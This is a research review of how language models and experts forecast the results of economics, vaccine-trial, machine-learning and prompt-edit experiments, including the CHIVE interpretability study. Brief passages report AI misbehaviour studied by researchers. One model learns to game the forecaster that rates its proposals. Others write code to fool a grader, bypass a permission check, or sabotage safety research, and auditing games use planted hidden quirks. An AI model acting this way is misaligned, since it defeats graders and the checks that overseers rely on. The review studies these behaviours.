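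A slope fitted to one set of experiments may be wrong for another. Shao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 simulate an experiment in which Americans were told that 79% of them think people should try to fight global warming. The message shifted people's beliefs about what others think by 0.351 standard deviations but the simulated beliefs by only 0.065, so halving the forecast would have made it less accurate.

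### Direct forecasts of economics experiments

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, asked newer models to forecast effects directly. The models received the registered plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomized experiments, and gave an estimate and a range for each effect without internet search. The main analysis covers 1,459 questions from 36 papers whose results first appeared in 2026. Vivalt scored each model only on papers that came out after that model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training text ends.

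This left 862 questions for GPT-6 Astra, from the 21 papers that had appeared since May. The model's median absolute error was 0.053 standard deviations. For a yes-or-no outcome that occurs in 30% of people, one standard deviation is about 46 percentage points, so the median error would be about 2.4 points.

The table gives the mean squared error on those 21 papers.

| Forecast | Knowledge cutoff | Mean squared error |
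|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | 0.021 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 0.024 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | January 2026 | 0.023 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | 0.023 |
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 0.030 |
| Average effect in the other papers | | 0.035 |
| Null forecast | | 0.040 |

Every model beat the null forecast, which behavioral scientists failed to do when forecasting the effects of nudges. Astra's error was about half the null forecast's. On the questions where Vivalt could subtract the experiments' sampling error, it fell to 38% of the null forecast's.

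The forecasts were also close to the right size, with a slope of 0.86 for Astra compared with 0.56 for GPT-4 in the survey archive. Vivalt's study used newer models, a different method and different experiments, so it is unclear which difference explains the improvement.

The models may still not have been able to pick the best flu reminder, which beat the average one by less than a percentage point. Astra's median error on such an outcome would be more than twice that difference. Vivalt's experiments had larger effects. The null forecast's score implies a typical effect of about 0.2 standard deviations, or about 9 percentage points on the same outcome. Vivalt also compared the models with simple rules rather than with people who had forecast the same experiments.

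#### Ranges and outliers

Each model gave ranges meant to contain the reported effect 80% of the time. Five of the six models' ranges contained it between 74.7% and 82.9% of the time, and the differences from 80% could be due to chance. GPT-5.1's ranges were too narrow and contained the effect 65.3% of the time.

A forecaster could meet the 80% target with useless ranges, by making four-fifths of them enormous and the rest tiny, so Vivalt also checked whether the models' errors were larger where they had given wider ranges. They generally were. Someone choosing an intervention can therefore use the width of the ranges to tell which forecasts most need testing by experiment.

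If a funder can run trials of only the most promising tenth of a set of interventions, ranking them by the top of the forecast range instead of the average forecast would replace 21% to 40% of the selection, depending on the model. This favors interventions that might work very well over ones that will probably work fairly well. But part of a wide range reflects expected sampling error, so a high upper end doesn't always mean there is a chance of a large true effect.

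A few papers with large errors account for much of each model's mean squared error, because Vivalt gave every paper equal weight and left extreme values in. Astra's score stayed between 0.018 and 0.022 when any one paper was left out, so the result doesn't depend on a single paper. Weighting questions equally, which gives papers with many questions more weight, narrows Astra's lead somewhat, to 0.016 against 0.026 for the null forecast.

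Unusually large effects increase the null forecast's error more than the models'. The four papers that appeared in January had much larger effects than the other 32, and they contribute about 44% of the null forecast's total error. Its mean squared error is 0.086 across all 36 papers but 0.054 without those four. GPT-5.1's error is 0.040 with or without them.

The sample favors experiments that are easy to forecast. Vivalt began with 14,103 questions drawn from the plans but excluded most of them because the papers reported no clearly matching result, or none that could be converted to the common scale. The plans also had to be detailed. Forecasts tended to be more accurate for longer plans, so a vague idea for an intervention may be harder to assess.

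### Field trials and groups

Good average accuracy across many studies doesn't guarantee a useful forecast of any one of them. In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o and four open-weight models to simulate the participants of two field trials that tried to raise COVID-19 vaccination, one in Sweden and one in rural Ghana. Official records showed who had been vaccinated. All five models were older or smaller than the ones Vivalt tested.

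Without data from the trial itself, the models did badly, missing vaccination rates by up to 75 percentage points. In Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 points among the participants used for testing. Four models that Batistoni and colleagues had fine-tuned on related trials and surveys predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. Only one of the unmodified open-weight models came close to the measured effects across the Swedish interventions. It did so by effectively forecasting no effect, since it predicted that about 2% of people would get vaccinated with or without an intervention.

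The researchers then fine-tuned the models on a pilot sample of one fifth of each trial's participants or villages. The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, in the forecast effects for the remaining participants.

| Forecast | Sweden | Ghana |
|---|---|---|
| Models fine-tuned on the pilot alone | 2.3 to 3.0 | 6.1 to 13.3 |
| The pilot's own estimates | 1.7 | 11.9 |
| Null forecast | 2.3 | 10.2 |
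| Largest error expected from sampling noise | 3.5 | 14.3 |

The fine-tuned models look much better, but so do two forecasts that require no model. Sampling noise could explain all the errors, so the trials can't show whether the models learned anything about the effects. In Sweden the models mostly reproduced the pilot's estimates. In Ghana the pilot was a poor guide. It suggested that the larger cash payment lowered vaccination by 6.9 points, but the payment raised vaccination by 11.2 points among the test participants.

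The Swedish models learned to predict who would get vaccinated, with a squared error 15 to 17% lower than that of a forecast giving everyone in a condition the same probability. A simple statistical model using four survey questions about vaccines predicted individuals about as well. But the Swedish models still underestimated the effect of the payment. They captured what correlates with vaccination better than what changes it, much like probes that predict a model's behavior but don't control it.

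In group experiments, participants also interact with each other. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to simulate groups discussing foreign-policy decisions, sometimes as equals and sometimes as advisers to a leader. The simulated and human effects had the same direction in five of six comparisons. This is encouraging for using simulations to choose which experiments to run, but with only six comparisons, coin flips would do at least as well about 11% of the time.

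Shao and colleagues found that simulated groups can miss an effect because they already score near the maximum without the intervention. In an experiment on people, an AI facilitator increased the number of facts that groups shared by 2.9 out of 30. Simulated groups of Claude Sonnet 5.5 already shared 27.2 facts without the facilitator, so an increase of 2.9 was impossible, and the facilitator increased the number by only 1.0.

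### Sensitive topics

*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o could predict the direction of effects, rather than their size. The test used conclusions from field experiments published in leading economics journals, such as "receiving housing vouchers reduces quarterly employment rates". For each one, GPT-4o had to choose between the true conclusion, its reverse, and a statement that there was no relationship. It chose correctly 78% of the time on 1,261 conclusions from 276 papers.

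Random guessing would be right a third of the time, which is too low a baseline. If most published conclusions report some effect, a forecaster can ignore the "no effect" option and be right about half the time by guessing between the other two.

GPT-4o's accuracy also varied widely between conclusions. It predicted 73% of them correctly almost every time it was asked, and got 16% wrong almost every time. Asking again and averaging the answers doesn't help with that 16%, because the model almost always gives the same wrong answer.

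Chen and colleagues attribute some of these failures to gender, ethnicity and social norms. Accuracy was over 87% for conclusions favorable to women or unfavorable to men, but 74% for conclusions favorable to men or unfavorable to women. For conclusions about ethnicity, it was 94% when they were positive and 80% when they were negative. This looks like a bias toward agreeable findings. It is weaker evidence that sensitive topics are hard in general, since both figures for ethnicity are above the overall average and accuracy on social norms, also 74%, is only slightly below it.

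GPT-4's forecasts of responses in the survey archive were broadly accurate across demographic groups, though Bickley notes some differences in favor of white and Republican samples.

### Leaked results

A language model's training text may include the result it is asked to forecast, either in the paper itself or in a talk or news story about it. The model could then repeat the result rather than predict it, and its score on old experiments would overstate how well it would forecast new ones.

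Ashokkumar and colleagues addressed this by separately scoring the studies that had not been published or posted by GPT-4's training cutoff, and the correlation remained high. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 version of the work by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues with slightly different totals, reported a correlation of 0.90 for unpublished studies and 0.85 overall. If GPT-4's accuracy had come from leaked results, it should have been less accurate on the unpublished studies.

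Vivalt included only papers released after the models' training cutoff. Because results often circulate before a paper does, Vivalt searched seminars, abstracts, authors' websites and the press for earlier disclosures, and excluded the paper if any turned up. Vivalt also asked the models to report any results they recalled. They reported none from the remaining papers but some from the excluded ones, so asking them could detect at least some leaks.

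Leaving out one paper at a time is a poor test for leakage, because even if a model had known one of the 21 papers' results perfectly, removing that paper would raise its average error by only 5%. Vivalt removed the best-forecast papers one after another, up to about half of them, and each model's forecasts were still more accurate than using the average effect in the other papers as the forecast. The older models provide another check. GPT-5.1's training text ended more than 18 months before the first of the May papers appeared, yet its mean squared error on them was a quarter lower than the null forecast's.

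Chen and colleagues did less to rule out the possibility that the model remembered published results. They used Claude to prepare the questions and GPT to answer them, which prevents one step from passing results to the next but doesn't affect what GPT learned in training. Most of the papers they tested came out before GPT-4o's training cutoff of October 2023. Accuracy was highest for papers from 2024, but there were few of these, and economics papers often circulate for years before a journal publishes them. Some of the 78% may therefore come from remembered results.

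The vaccination trials show how hard it is to tell whether a single forecast came from memory. GPT-4o put the effect of the Swedish payment at 4.2 points, which is the published estimate, whereas the effect among the test participants was 4.7, so the model may have remembered the paper. But Batistoni and colleagues found that OLMo 2, whose public training data includes the Swedish trial, didn't reproduce the trial's results. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 5.5 recognized the global warming experiment in all 20 of Shao and colleagues' checks but never reproduced the 79% figure when they tested its recall.

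## How well experts and language models forecast machine-learning experiments

Machine-learning experiments resemble a developer's choice between two ways of training a model more closely than vaccination trials do, and some of the forecasters run such experiments for a living.

### Picking the better of two methods

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether forecasters can tell which of two research ideas, such as two methods of jailbreaking a model, will work better. The researchers took both ideas in each pair from the same conference paper, because results from different papers may reflect different test conditions. The winner was the idea that did better on more benchmarks. After students checked the pairs against the original papers, 1,585 remained for testing. At least one idea in each pair was too recent to appear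 in the training text of GPT-4.1, the model the researchers built on.

For 45 of the pairs, all about language processing, the researchers recruited 25 experts, five for each of five topics. The experts spent about nine minutes on each pair, and the majority vote of the five counted as their forecast. It was right 48.9% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The researchers' system was right 64.4% of the time. It combined GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on 6,000 older pairs, with a search tool that summarized related papers.

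Experts agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues say is similar to the agreement between reviewers at a large AI conference. But five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time, so the experts had little shared knowledge that a vote could reveal. Taking only the best expert on each topic raises the accuracy to 60.0%, but the researchers chose those experts by their scores on the same pairs, so luck inflates that figure.

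The system beat the experts by 29 correct answers to 22, a gap that could be due to chance. Its 77% accuracy on all 1,585 pairs is much stronger evidence of forecasting skill. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored about 51%. The fine-tuned system gives only a verdict, with no explanation. When the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning first, accuracy fell to 48%.

The system might have learned a shortcut, such as preferring whichever idea sounds more sophisticated. To test for this, Wen and colleagues compared its accuracy on pairs where the newer idea won and pairs where it lost, did the same for the idea with the longer description, and added the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas. Only length made a noticeable difference, and it was slight. They also tested 289 other shortcuts suggested by a language model. On average, the system was right 81.3% of the time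 when the shortcut pointed to the winner and 68.5% when it pointed to the loser. A forecaster that relied entirely on one shortcut would have got nearly all of the second group wrong. Because of the 13-point gap, the researchers say they can't rule out some reliance on surface features.

### How a two-way forecast can score below 50%

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, got a similar result from a far smaller model. They built 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards, which rank methods by benchmark score. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, on most of these pairs, which raised its accuracy on the rest from 20.13% to 77.1%. GPT-5 scored 61.1% without this fine-tuning.

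A score of 20% on a question with two possible answers looks much worse than guessing. It is so low because the researchers asked about each pair twice, with the order of the ideas reversed the second time, and gave credit only if the model picked the winner both times. Wen and colleagues scored their models in the same way. The accuracy is therefore

accuracy = share of pairs with the same pick in both orders × share of those picks that are right

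Three forecasters who know nothing about research would get very different scores:

| Forecaster | Same pick in both orders | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the idea listed first | 0% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin each time | 50% | 25% |
| Tosses a coin once and keeps to the result | 100% | 50% |

The untrained Qwen model scored slightly lower than the second forecaster. On Wen and colleagues' pairs it scored 2.69%, which suggests that it was choosing almost entirely by position. After fine-tuning, it made the same pick in both orders more than 85% of the time. A forecaster could reach 50% just by learning to ignore the order, so this may account for much of the rise from 20% to 77%. The experts in the earlier study judged each pair only once, so their chance level was 50%, and the comparison with them was stricter for the system than it appears.

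The skill carried over only partly to new material. On 705 more recent pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and the properties of molecules, the fine-tuned Qwen model scored 45.7%, about the same as GPT-5. Mule and colleagues drew their main training and test ideas from the same years, so the 77.1% score doesn't show how well the model would forecast later research.

Language models without special training do somewhat better than chance at predicting which of two finished programs will perform better. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) tested two models on 18,438 pairs of solutions to machine-learning tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the better solution 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 did so 58.8% of the time, compared with 50.8% for always choosing the more complex solution.

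### Published results as a biased sample

Pairs taken from papers and leaderboards overrepresent successful new methods, because researchers are more likely to publish a new method if it worked. A larger sample wouldn't fix this. Suppose researchers try 100 new methods and 30 beat the existing one. If they publish 27 of the successes and 7 of the failures, the new method wins in 79% of published comparisons. A forecaster who always picks the new method would look skilled on the published pairs, but would be right only 30% of the time about methods nobody has tried.

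Wen and colleagues' system passed a stress test for bias toward newer ideas, the simplest version of this problem. Mule and colleagues found that most of their trained models favored newer ideas on the easiest pairs. One model's explanations sometimes cited an idea's being more recent as the reason for choosing it, although the descriptions contained no dates.

A better safeguard is to test forecasts on results that nobody selected for publication. Wen and colleagues did this with 33 pairs of ideas from an earlier study, in which researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea. Their system was right on 21 of the 33 (63.6%), which isn't clearly better than chance with so few pairs.

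In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) built a larger sample by having three language models propose 288 changes to working programs for eight data-science competitions. They asked for half of the changes to improve the score and half to worsen it while still looking reasonable, then ran them all. Of the changes meant to improve the score, 88% of Claude Fable 5.1's did so, compared with 62% of GPT-6 Astra's and 52% of Kimi K3's.

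Five models then forecast each new score from the code and the proposed change. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, getting the direction right for 82% of the changes. Giving the same answer every time would have been right for a little over half. Its forecasts had an R², the square of the correlation between forecasts and results, of 0.49. Under simple assumptions, that means the change it ranked first would produce about 70% of the gain from the best change. Accuracy varied greatly between tasks. GPT-6 Astra's R² was 0.02 on a leaf-identification competition and 0.81 on another competition.

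Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate the size of changes. When a score actually rose by 2 standard deviations, Opus had predicted a rise of about 1.2. But a developer sees the forecast first and wants to know what will follow from it. The study's figures also give the slope needed to correct a forecast:

slope for correcting forecasts = R² ÷ slope of forecasts against results

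For Opus, this slope is 0.49 ÷ 0.61, or 0.80, so when Opus predicts a rise of 1, the developer should expect a rise of about 0.8. The other four models have slopes between 0.6 and 0.75, so by this measure every model overestimates, as GPT-4 did in the survey experiments. The models can overestimate in this sense and still underestimate the largest results. Those results are partly due to things no forecaster could foresee, so even good forecasts fall short of them.

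Bansal and colleagues ran each change only once, so they couldn't tell how much of the remaining error was noise. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) estimated the noise for 1,173 experiments that AI models and people had proposed while working on four research tasks. They measured errors relative to the usual change from one experiment's score to the next. Predicting that the last score would repeat gave an error of 0.608. They repeated 24 of the experiments nine times each and found that even a forecaster who knew the true average scores would have an error of at least 0.211. The best models' errors were about halfway between these two figures.

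### What improves the forecasts

Studying a problem closely before forecasting had no measurable benefit in *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026). Six models read recent papers, searched the literature, proposed 415 small experiments and gave the probability that each would pass a threshold the model had set. A separate program attempted every experiment, including those the model had ranked low. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.192, better than the 0.240 from using the average pass rate on the other papers. But a fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the written plans, did about as well. The explanations that Ning and colleagues gave their forecaster likewise had no measurable benefit.

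Results from earlier experiments improve forecasts much more. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, collected 2,653 such results from nine set-ups, which ranged from training a small language model from scratch to making an existing one run faster. When Claude Opus 5 forecast the effects of changes it hadn't seen, the rank correlation between its forecasts and the actual effects averaged 0.506 across five set-ups without any earlier results, and 0.774 with results from the same set-up. In a separate test on five set-ups that all involved training from scratch, results from the other set-ups raised the correlation from 0.628 to 0.729.

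Access to records improved forecasts more than the choice of model did. On one set-up, the weakest of 13 models ranked changes better with records than the strongest did without them. Giving Opus more time to reason on that set-up raised its correlation only from 0.609 to 0.648, while records raised it to 0.892.

A forecaster still needs to know when an old result applies. In one case, a simple statistical method predicted that a new variant of a training algorithm called Muon would improve a small model, Nanochat, because most similar changes had helped elsewhere. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made it worse. Opus predicted the resulting loss almost exactly without any records of past changes.

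A small pilot experiment can improve the forecast of a full experiment's result. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, found that language models were unreliable at predicting scores, so they had a model rank 15 candidate programs at each step of an automated research project instead. Ranking raised the final result on a benchmark from 0.684 to 0.711. When the model could run small pilot experiments before ranking, the result rose to 0.729. Running all 15 candidates in full at every step and keeping the best would have given 0.748, so ranking with pilots achieved about 70% of the possible gain.

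A forecaster can become less accurate when it is used to train another model. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one model to propose changes that a second model, the forecaster, would rate highly. Before this training, about 70% of the first model's proposals for one family of language models made them worse. Early in training, the forecaster picked the better of two proposals 72% of the time. By the end it did so only 37% of the time, because the first model had learned to make proposals that the forecaster overrated, a form of the winner's curse. Lin and colleagues largely prevented this decline by regularly testing the highest-rated proposals and giving the forecaster the results, which kept its accuracy at 61% or above.

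### Knowing which outcomes are predictable

A forecaster with low average accuracy can still be useful if they know when they are likely to be right. The clearest evidence comes from outside machine learning. Sehwag, Lau and colleagues tested forecasts of 405 results from recent physics, biology and chemistry studies in *SciPredict*. Human experts were right about 20% of the time, and accuracy ranged from 14% to 26% across language models.

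The experts also rated how predictable each outcome was without running the experiment. Their accuracy was about 5% on the outcomes they rated least predictable and about 80% on those they rated most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% regardless of the predictability or confidence they reported. A laboratory could therefore skip some experiments on the experts' advice, but not on the models'. It couldn't skip many, because at most a fifth of the outcomes can have been in the group where the experts reached 80%, assuming their accuracy averaged 20% and was at least 5% in every group.

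Language models can sometimes tell which of their forecasts are less reliable. In Vivalt's economics study, they gave wider ranges where their errors were larger. The natural-science results don't show that machine-learning experts can do the same. The experts in Wen and colleagues' study gave a reason for each choice, but the study reports only how often they were right.

### Benchmark scores and unwanted behavior

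Some of these experiments concern behavior. A jailbreaking benchmark measures how often a model breaks its rules, and alignment was one of the five topics on which Wen and colleagues tested experts. But most of the others measure how well a model predicts text or solves a problem. There are several reasons to expect forecasts about unwanted behavior to be less accurate.

Researchers have published many thousands of benchmark results but far fewer experiments that compare remedies for the same unwanted behavior. Wang and colleagues found that forecasts depend heavily on records of past results. Even with records, correlations were lowest in their two set-ups for further training of an existing model, which most resemble a remedy. Those correlations were 0.70 and 0.62, compared with 0.78 to 0.90 in the other three set-ups.

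The two-way tests also leave out the possibility that both options fail, which matters to a developer comparing remedies for flattery. The researchers removed ties, so every pair has a winner. Mule and colleagues also left out pairs with nearly equal scores, and their model was less accurate on the closest remaining pairs (71%) than on those further apart (about 85%). Remedies that differ only slightly in effect would be even harder to rank.

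Finally, a benchmark gain is measured on a fixed set of questions, and a remedy can succeed on those but fail on others, as with the poisonous recipes. There is little direct evidence on forecasting safety research, but it is discouraging. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that researchers, including those running the experiments, often failed to predict the results of six AI safety experiments, as did ten leading AI models.

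## Forecasting which prompt changes stop a behavior

Prompt edits are the easiest remedies to try, so researchers can measure thousands of them and check forecasts against the results. Karvonen and colleagues did this in August 2026 with a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). It searches ordinary conversations for unexpected behavior, mostly mistakes and odd choices rather than misconduct, and identifies which prompt changes affect that behavior. Other language models then try to forecast those effects.

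### How CHIVE works

CHIVE has four steps: sample, screen, investigate and verify. It samples by sending 4,714 prompts to the model under study and collecting 30 responses to each. More than 90% of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

Claude Opus 4.6 then screens the responses, rating how unexpected the behavior is from 1 to 5. A prompt goes forward if the rating is at least 3 and the behavior appears in at least 30% of responses, since 30 responses are too few to measure rarer behaviors well. Opus also writes a yes-or-no question to determine whether a response shows the behavior. This question stays the same for the rest of the investigation, so the rates before and after an edit are comparable.

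Opus edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and measures how much the rate changes. It does this about 10 to 15 times for each behavior, testing both its leading explanation and alternatives. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answers the yes-or-no question for every response.

Finally, a judge model scores how well the experiments support the explanation. CHIVE averages five such scores and keeps investigations that average at least 8 out of 10. Each investigation costs about $1.90 in Opus fees. For Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, the process yielded 1,408 investigations.

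Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the written explanations to be partly wrong, so they grade forecasters only against the measured effects of the edits.

### The misread function

One investigation concerned a short piece of code that Gemma had to explain. It contained a function, randomNum, that takes two numbers named max and min and computes

result = (random number from 0 up to 1 × max, rounded down) + min

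With a max of 10 and a min of 2, the first part runs from 0 to 9, so the result runs from 2 to 11. Gemma usually worked through each step correctly and then stated that the result ran from 2 to 9. Opus suspected the parameter names, because "max" sounds like the largest possible result. It tried these edits, among others:

| Version of the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| Original, with max and min | 87% |
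| Renamed a and b | 3% |
| Renamed max and offset | 7% |
| Renamed a and min | 17% |
| Renamed range and offset | 20% |
| Renamed upper and lower | 57% |
| Original names, with a request to find bugs | 43% |
| Original names, with a comment explaining what each number does | 73% |
| Original names, without the surrounding code | 93% |

The first two rows show the 26 of 30 and 1 of 30 responses mentioned earlier. The two names cause many errors only when they appear together, and a new pair that also suggests limits brings back much of the problem. Adding an explanatory comment, which a programmer might try first, made little difference.

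### From experiments to forecasting questions

Forecasters judge up to four claims from each investigation. Two come from the edits that revealed the most about the cause, and two from edits that ruled out a plausible cause. A model that doesn't know the results describes each edit in words, so the description can't give the answer away. The forecaster sees the original conversation, the behavior, its original rate and the edit. It then gives the probability that the edit would change the rate by at least 30 percentage points in either direction.

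Under the rule described earlier, a claim that an edit stops the behavior counts as true if the edit changes the rate by at least 50 points and false if it changes the rate by at most 15. The claim about renaming the parameters to a and b is therefore true. The explanatory comment changed the rate by 14 points, so the claim about it would narrowly count as false. The request to find bugs falls between the cutoffs and would be excluded, although a developer might welcome an edit that makes an error half as common. Because the cutoffs are so far apart, sampling error is very unlikely to turn a false claim into a true one.

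The false claims are hard to spot because Opus had selected each of those edits as promising enough to test. Random edits would be easier to forecast, since most change nothing. About half the claims are true, so a forecaster can't do well by always giving the same answer.

These questions only require forecasters to predict whether an edit has a large effect. Forecasters don't have to predict whether the behavior will become rarer or more common, or which of several edits works best and by how much. Many of the edits also reveal a cause but can't be used as fixes. For example, a developer can't rename the parameters in a user's code.

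### What the filters remove

Karvonen and colleagues put the claims through three filters. First, a judge model removes claims with vague explanations, such as that a certain mix of story elements tends to produce a certain character name. Next, an agent redoes each edit from its written description, and the claim is kept only if the result is the same. The last filter removes claims whose edit changed more than one thing. For Gemma, the filters and the balancing of true and false claims reduced 4,433 claims to 1,294.

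Filtering is meant to exclude effects that are real but probably unpredictable. For example, a small change of wording might change the name of a story's heroine from Sarah to Anna, which nobody could have predicted from what is now known about the model. Including many such cases would lower every forecaster's score and hide differences between forecasters. But filtering also means that the scores apply to behaviors with tidy causes. The forecasters did slightly worse on the unfiltered claims, and the comparison between tools came out the same.

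The test also leaves out rare behaviors. A behavior that occurs in 40% of responses can't fall by 50 points, so even if an edit eliminated it, the claim about that edit would not count as true. Serious misconduct usually occurs in far fewer than 40% of responses.

The second filter removed about 10% of claims, which shows that a prompt edit can work once and then fail. In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) tested a safety instruction on simulated groups of AI agents. To pass a preregistered check, the instruction had to raise the agents' protective speech to more than 1.2 times its usual level. It passed with both models in a small pilot but failed in all four combinations of model and language in the main experiment, with ratios of 0.74, 0.99, 1.00 and 1.17.

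### Forecasts with and without tools

The main forecaster was Claude Opus 4.8. In the transcript-only baseline it had only the conversation and the claim. In the other conditions it could also consult a tool that reads Gemma's activations, up to five times per claim. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools:

- an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations
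- a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in ordinary prose
- a sparse autoencoder, which lists the strongest features at each chosen point in the text, with a label for each

| Information | AUROC | Correct on true claims | Correct on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 73% | 74% |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | about 69% | about 76% |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 63% | 81% |
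| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | about 66% | about 77% |

The approximate figures are calculated from the published shares of answers that each tool changed. Overall accuracy was about 73% with the transcript alone and between 71% and 73% with each tool, so none of the tools improved it.

Each tool changed between 8% and 16% of the forecaster's answers, mostly toward predicting that the edit would do nothing. This made the forecaster more accurate on false claims and less accurate on true ones, and the gains and losses roughly canceled out.

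The tools did not help other forecasters either. GPT-5.5 had an AUROC of 0.819 from the transcript alone and 0.809 to 0.812 with the tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro's AUROC fell from 0.793 to 0.746 with the sparse autoencoder and to 0.654 with the natural-language autoencoder. Karvonen and colleagues also varied the number of tool calls, had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the prompts, and repeated the test on Qwen3-8B. When Qwen wrote out its reasoning before answering, the transcript-only AUROC rose to 0.87, but the tools still did not improve it.

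All the forecasters in the study were language models, so it doesn't show how well a developer would do on the same questions, or whether a person would benefit more from the tools.

### Why the tools did not help

Karvonen and colleagues looked for an answer in the output of the natural-language autoencoder, the easiest of the three to read. Knowing that a feature of the prompt causes the behavior would help forecast the effect of an edit. The output usually mentioned both the feature and the behavior, but the forecaster could already see both in the transcript. A judge model found an explicit statement that the feature caused the behavior for only 3 of 479 true claims, or 0.6%. Checking every position in the text, instead of only those the forecaster had chosen, raised this to 1.2%.

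Vaguer hints were more common, appearing for 47% of true claims but also for 30% of false ones. Adding them to the transcript-only forecasts improved the AUROC by just 0.001.

Some hints were misleading. In one case, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The transcript-only forecaster identified this and gave a 56% chance that changing the default would change the behavior, and it did. With the autoencoder's descriptions, the forecaster lowered its estimate to 32%, because they mentioned many famous streamers and xqc is one.

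The same kinds of tools have helped in auditing games, in which researchers train a model to have a hidden quirk and an auditor tries to find it. A planted quirk tends to appear in the activations as something unrelated to the prompt. For example, if researchers have trained a model to keep a word secret, an auditor can look for an active concept that nobody has mentioned. The natural behaviors in CHIVE, by contrast, had causes that were in the prompt, and the difficulty was telling which part of the prompt caused them.

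That suggests a tool for measuring influence might do better than one for describing content. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues found some support for this in *Pando*. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, such as whether to buy a car given ten facts about it. A forecaster saw ten decisions and had to predict others. When the models gave no explanation, the forecaster was right 75.0% of the time without a tool, 74.9% with a sparse autoencoder, and 79.7% with relevance patching, which estimates how much each fact contributed to a decision.

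The gain is less impressive compared with another of the paper's baselines. A simple program that took a vote among possible rules consistent with the ten decisions scored 77.1% without looking inside the models. When the models had learned to give misleading explanations, it scored 78.5%, about the same as the 78.7% for relevance patching. The program had the advantage of knowing what form the rules took, but part of the tool's benefit may still have come from making up for the forecaster's poor use of its ten examples.

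### The tools in practical use

The result matters to some of the people who produced it because Anthropic often uses tools like these in its system cards. In a post accompanying the paper, Karvonen and colleagues describe two differences between their test and how system cards use the tools. Most of CHIVE's behaviors are simple, while system cards examine behaviors such as writing code to fool a grader, which may leave clearer traces in the activations. System cards also tend to describe what a model believed rather than what it would have done under other conditions.

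They don't think the second difference fully excuses the tools. Suppose a tool indicates that a model bypassed a permission check because it considered this legitimate. That is reassuring only if the model would have respected the check had it not considered the bypass legitimate, which is a forecast about an intervention. They conclude that causal claims based on such tools should count only as "suggestive evidence" for now. They also note that most case studies in system cards lack a transcript-only comparison, so it is hard to tell how much the tool contributed.

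In a comment included in the forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, co-author Marks calls the test fair and says it lowered his opinion of the tools. He had thought they might help when the cause wasn't obvious. In one such case, a model had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and always picked *Phineas and Ferb*. Its reasoning mentioned that the show was a hit, but the main cause was that it came first in the list. Moving it to the end cut the rate from 30 of 30 responses to 4 of 30. Marks remains more hopeful about using the tools in the cases described earlier, where testing a model's behavior can't settle the question.

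The study has other limits. The forecasters could read activations but not change them through steering or similar methods, because that would come close to running the experiment. Nobody knows the highest achievable score, since some effects may be impossible to predict. The failure may be due to these particular tools, to how the forecasters used them, or to activations, which might not contain the causal link.

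Karvonen and colleagues tested a common defense of the tools, which is that they suggest explanations researchers wouldn't have thought of, even if they can't confirm them. The test used four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had pointed to a cause. In one, an early version of a Claude model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. Karvonen and colleagues described each behavior to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses at the cause. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which may have made the guessing easier.

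### Models forecasting their own behavior

If a model could forecast how an edit would change its own behavior, developers could ask it. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B, to do this. Each learned from about 37,000 to 40,000 claims about itself. For each claim, the model saw one of its own conversations and answered yes or no.

They then tested the models on a different kind of question. Some prompts contained a user's opinion about who was in the wrong in a personal dispute, and others contained a hint about the answer to a multiple-choice question. The model had to say whether removing the opinion or hint would change its answer. Half the correct answers were yes, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The accuracies below are calculated from the published error rates.

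| Model and question | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8, reading the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, opinions | 50% | 87% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B, hints | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, opinions | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, hints | 59% | 72% | 80% |

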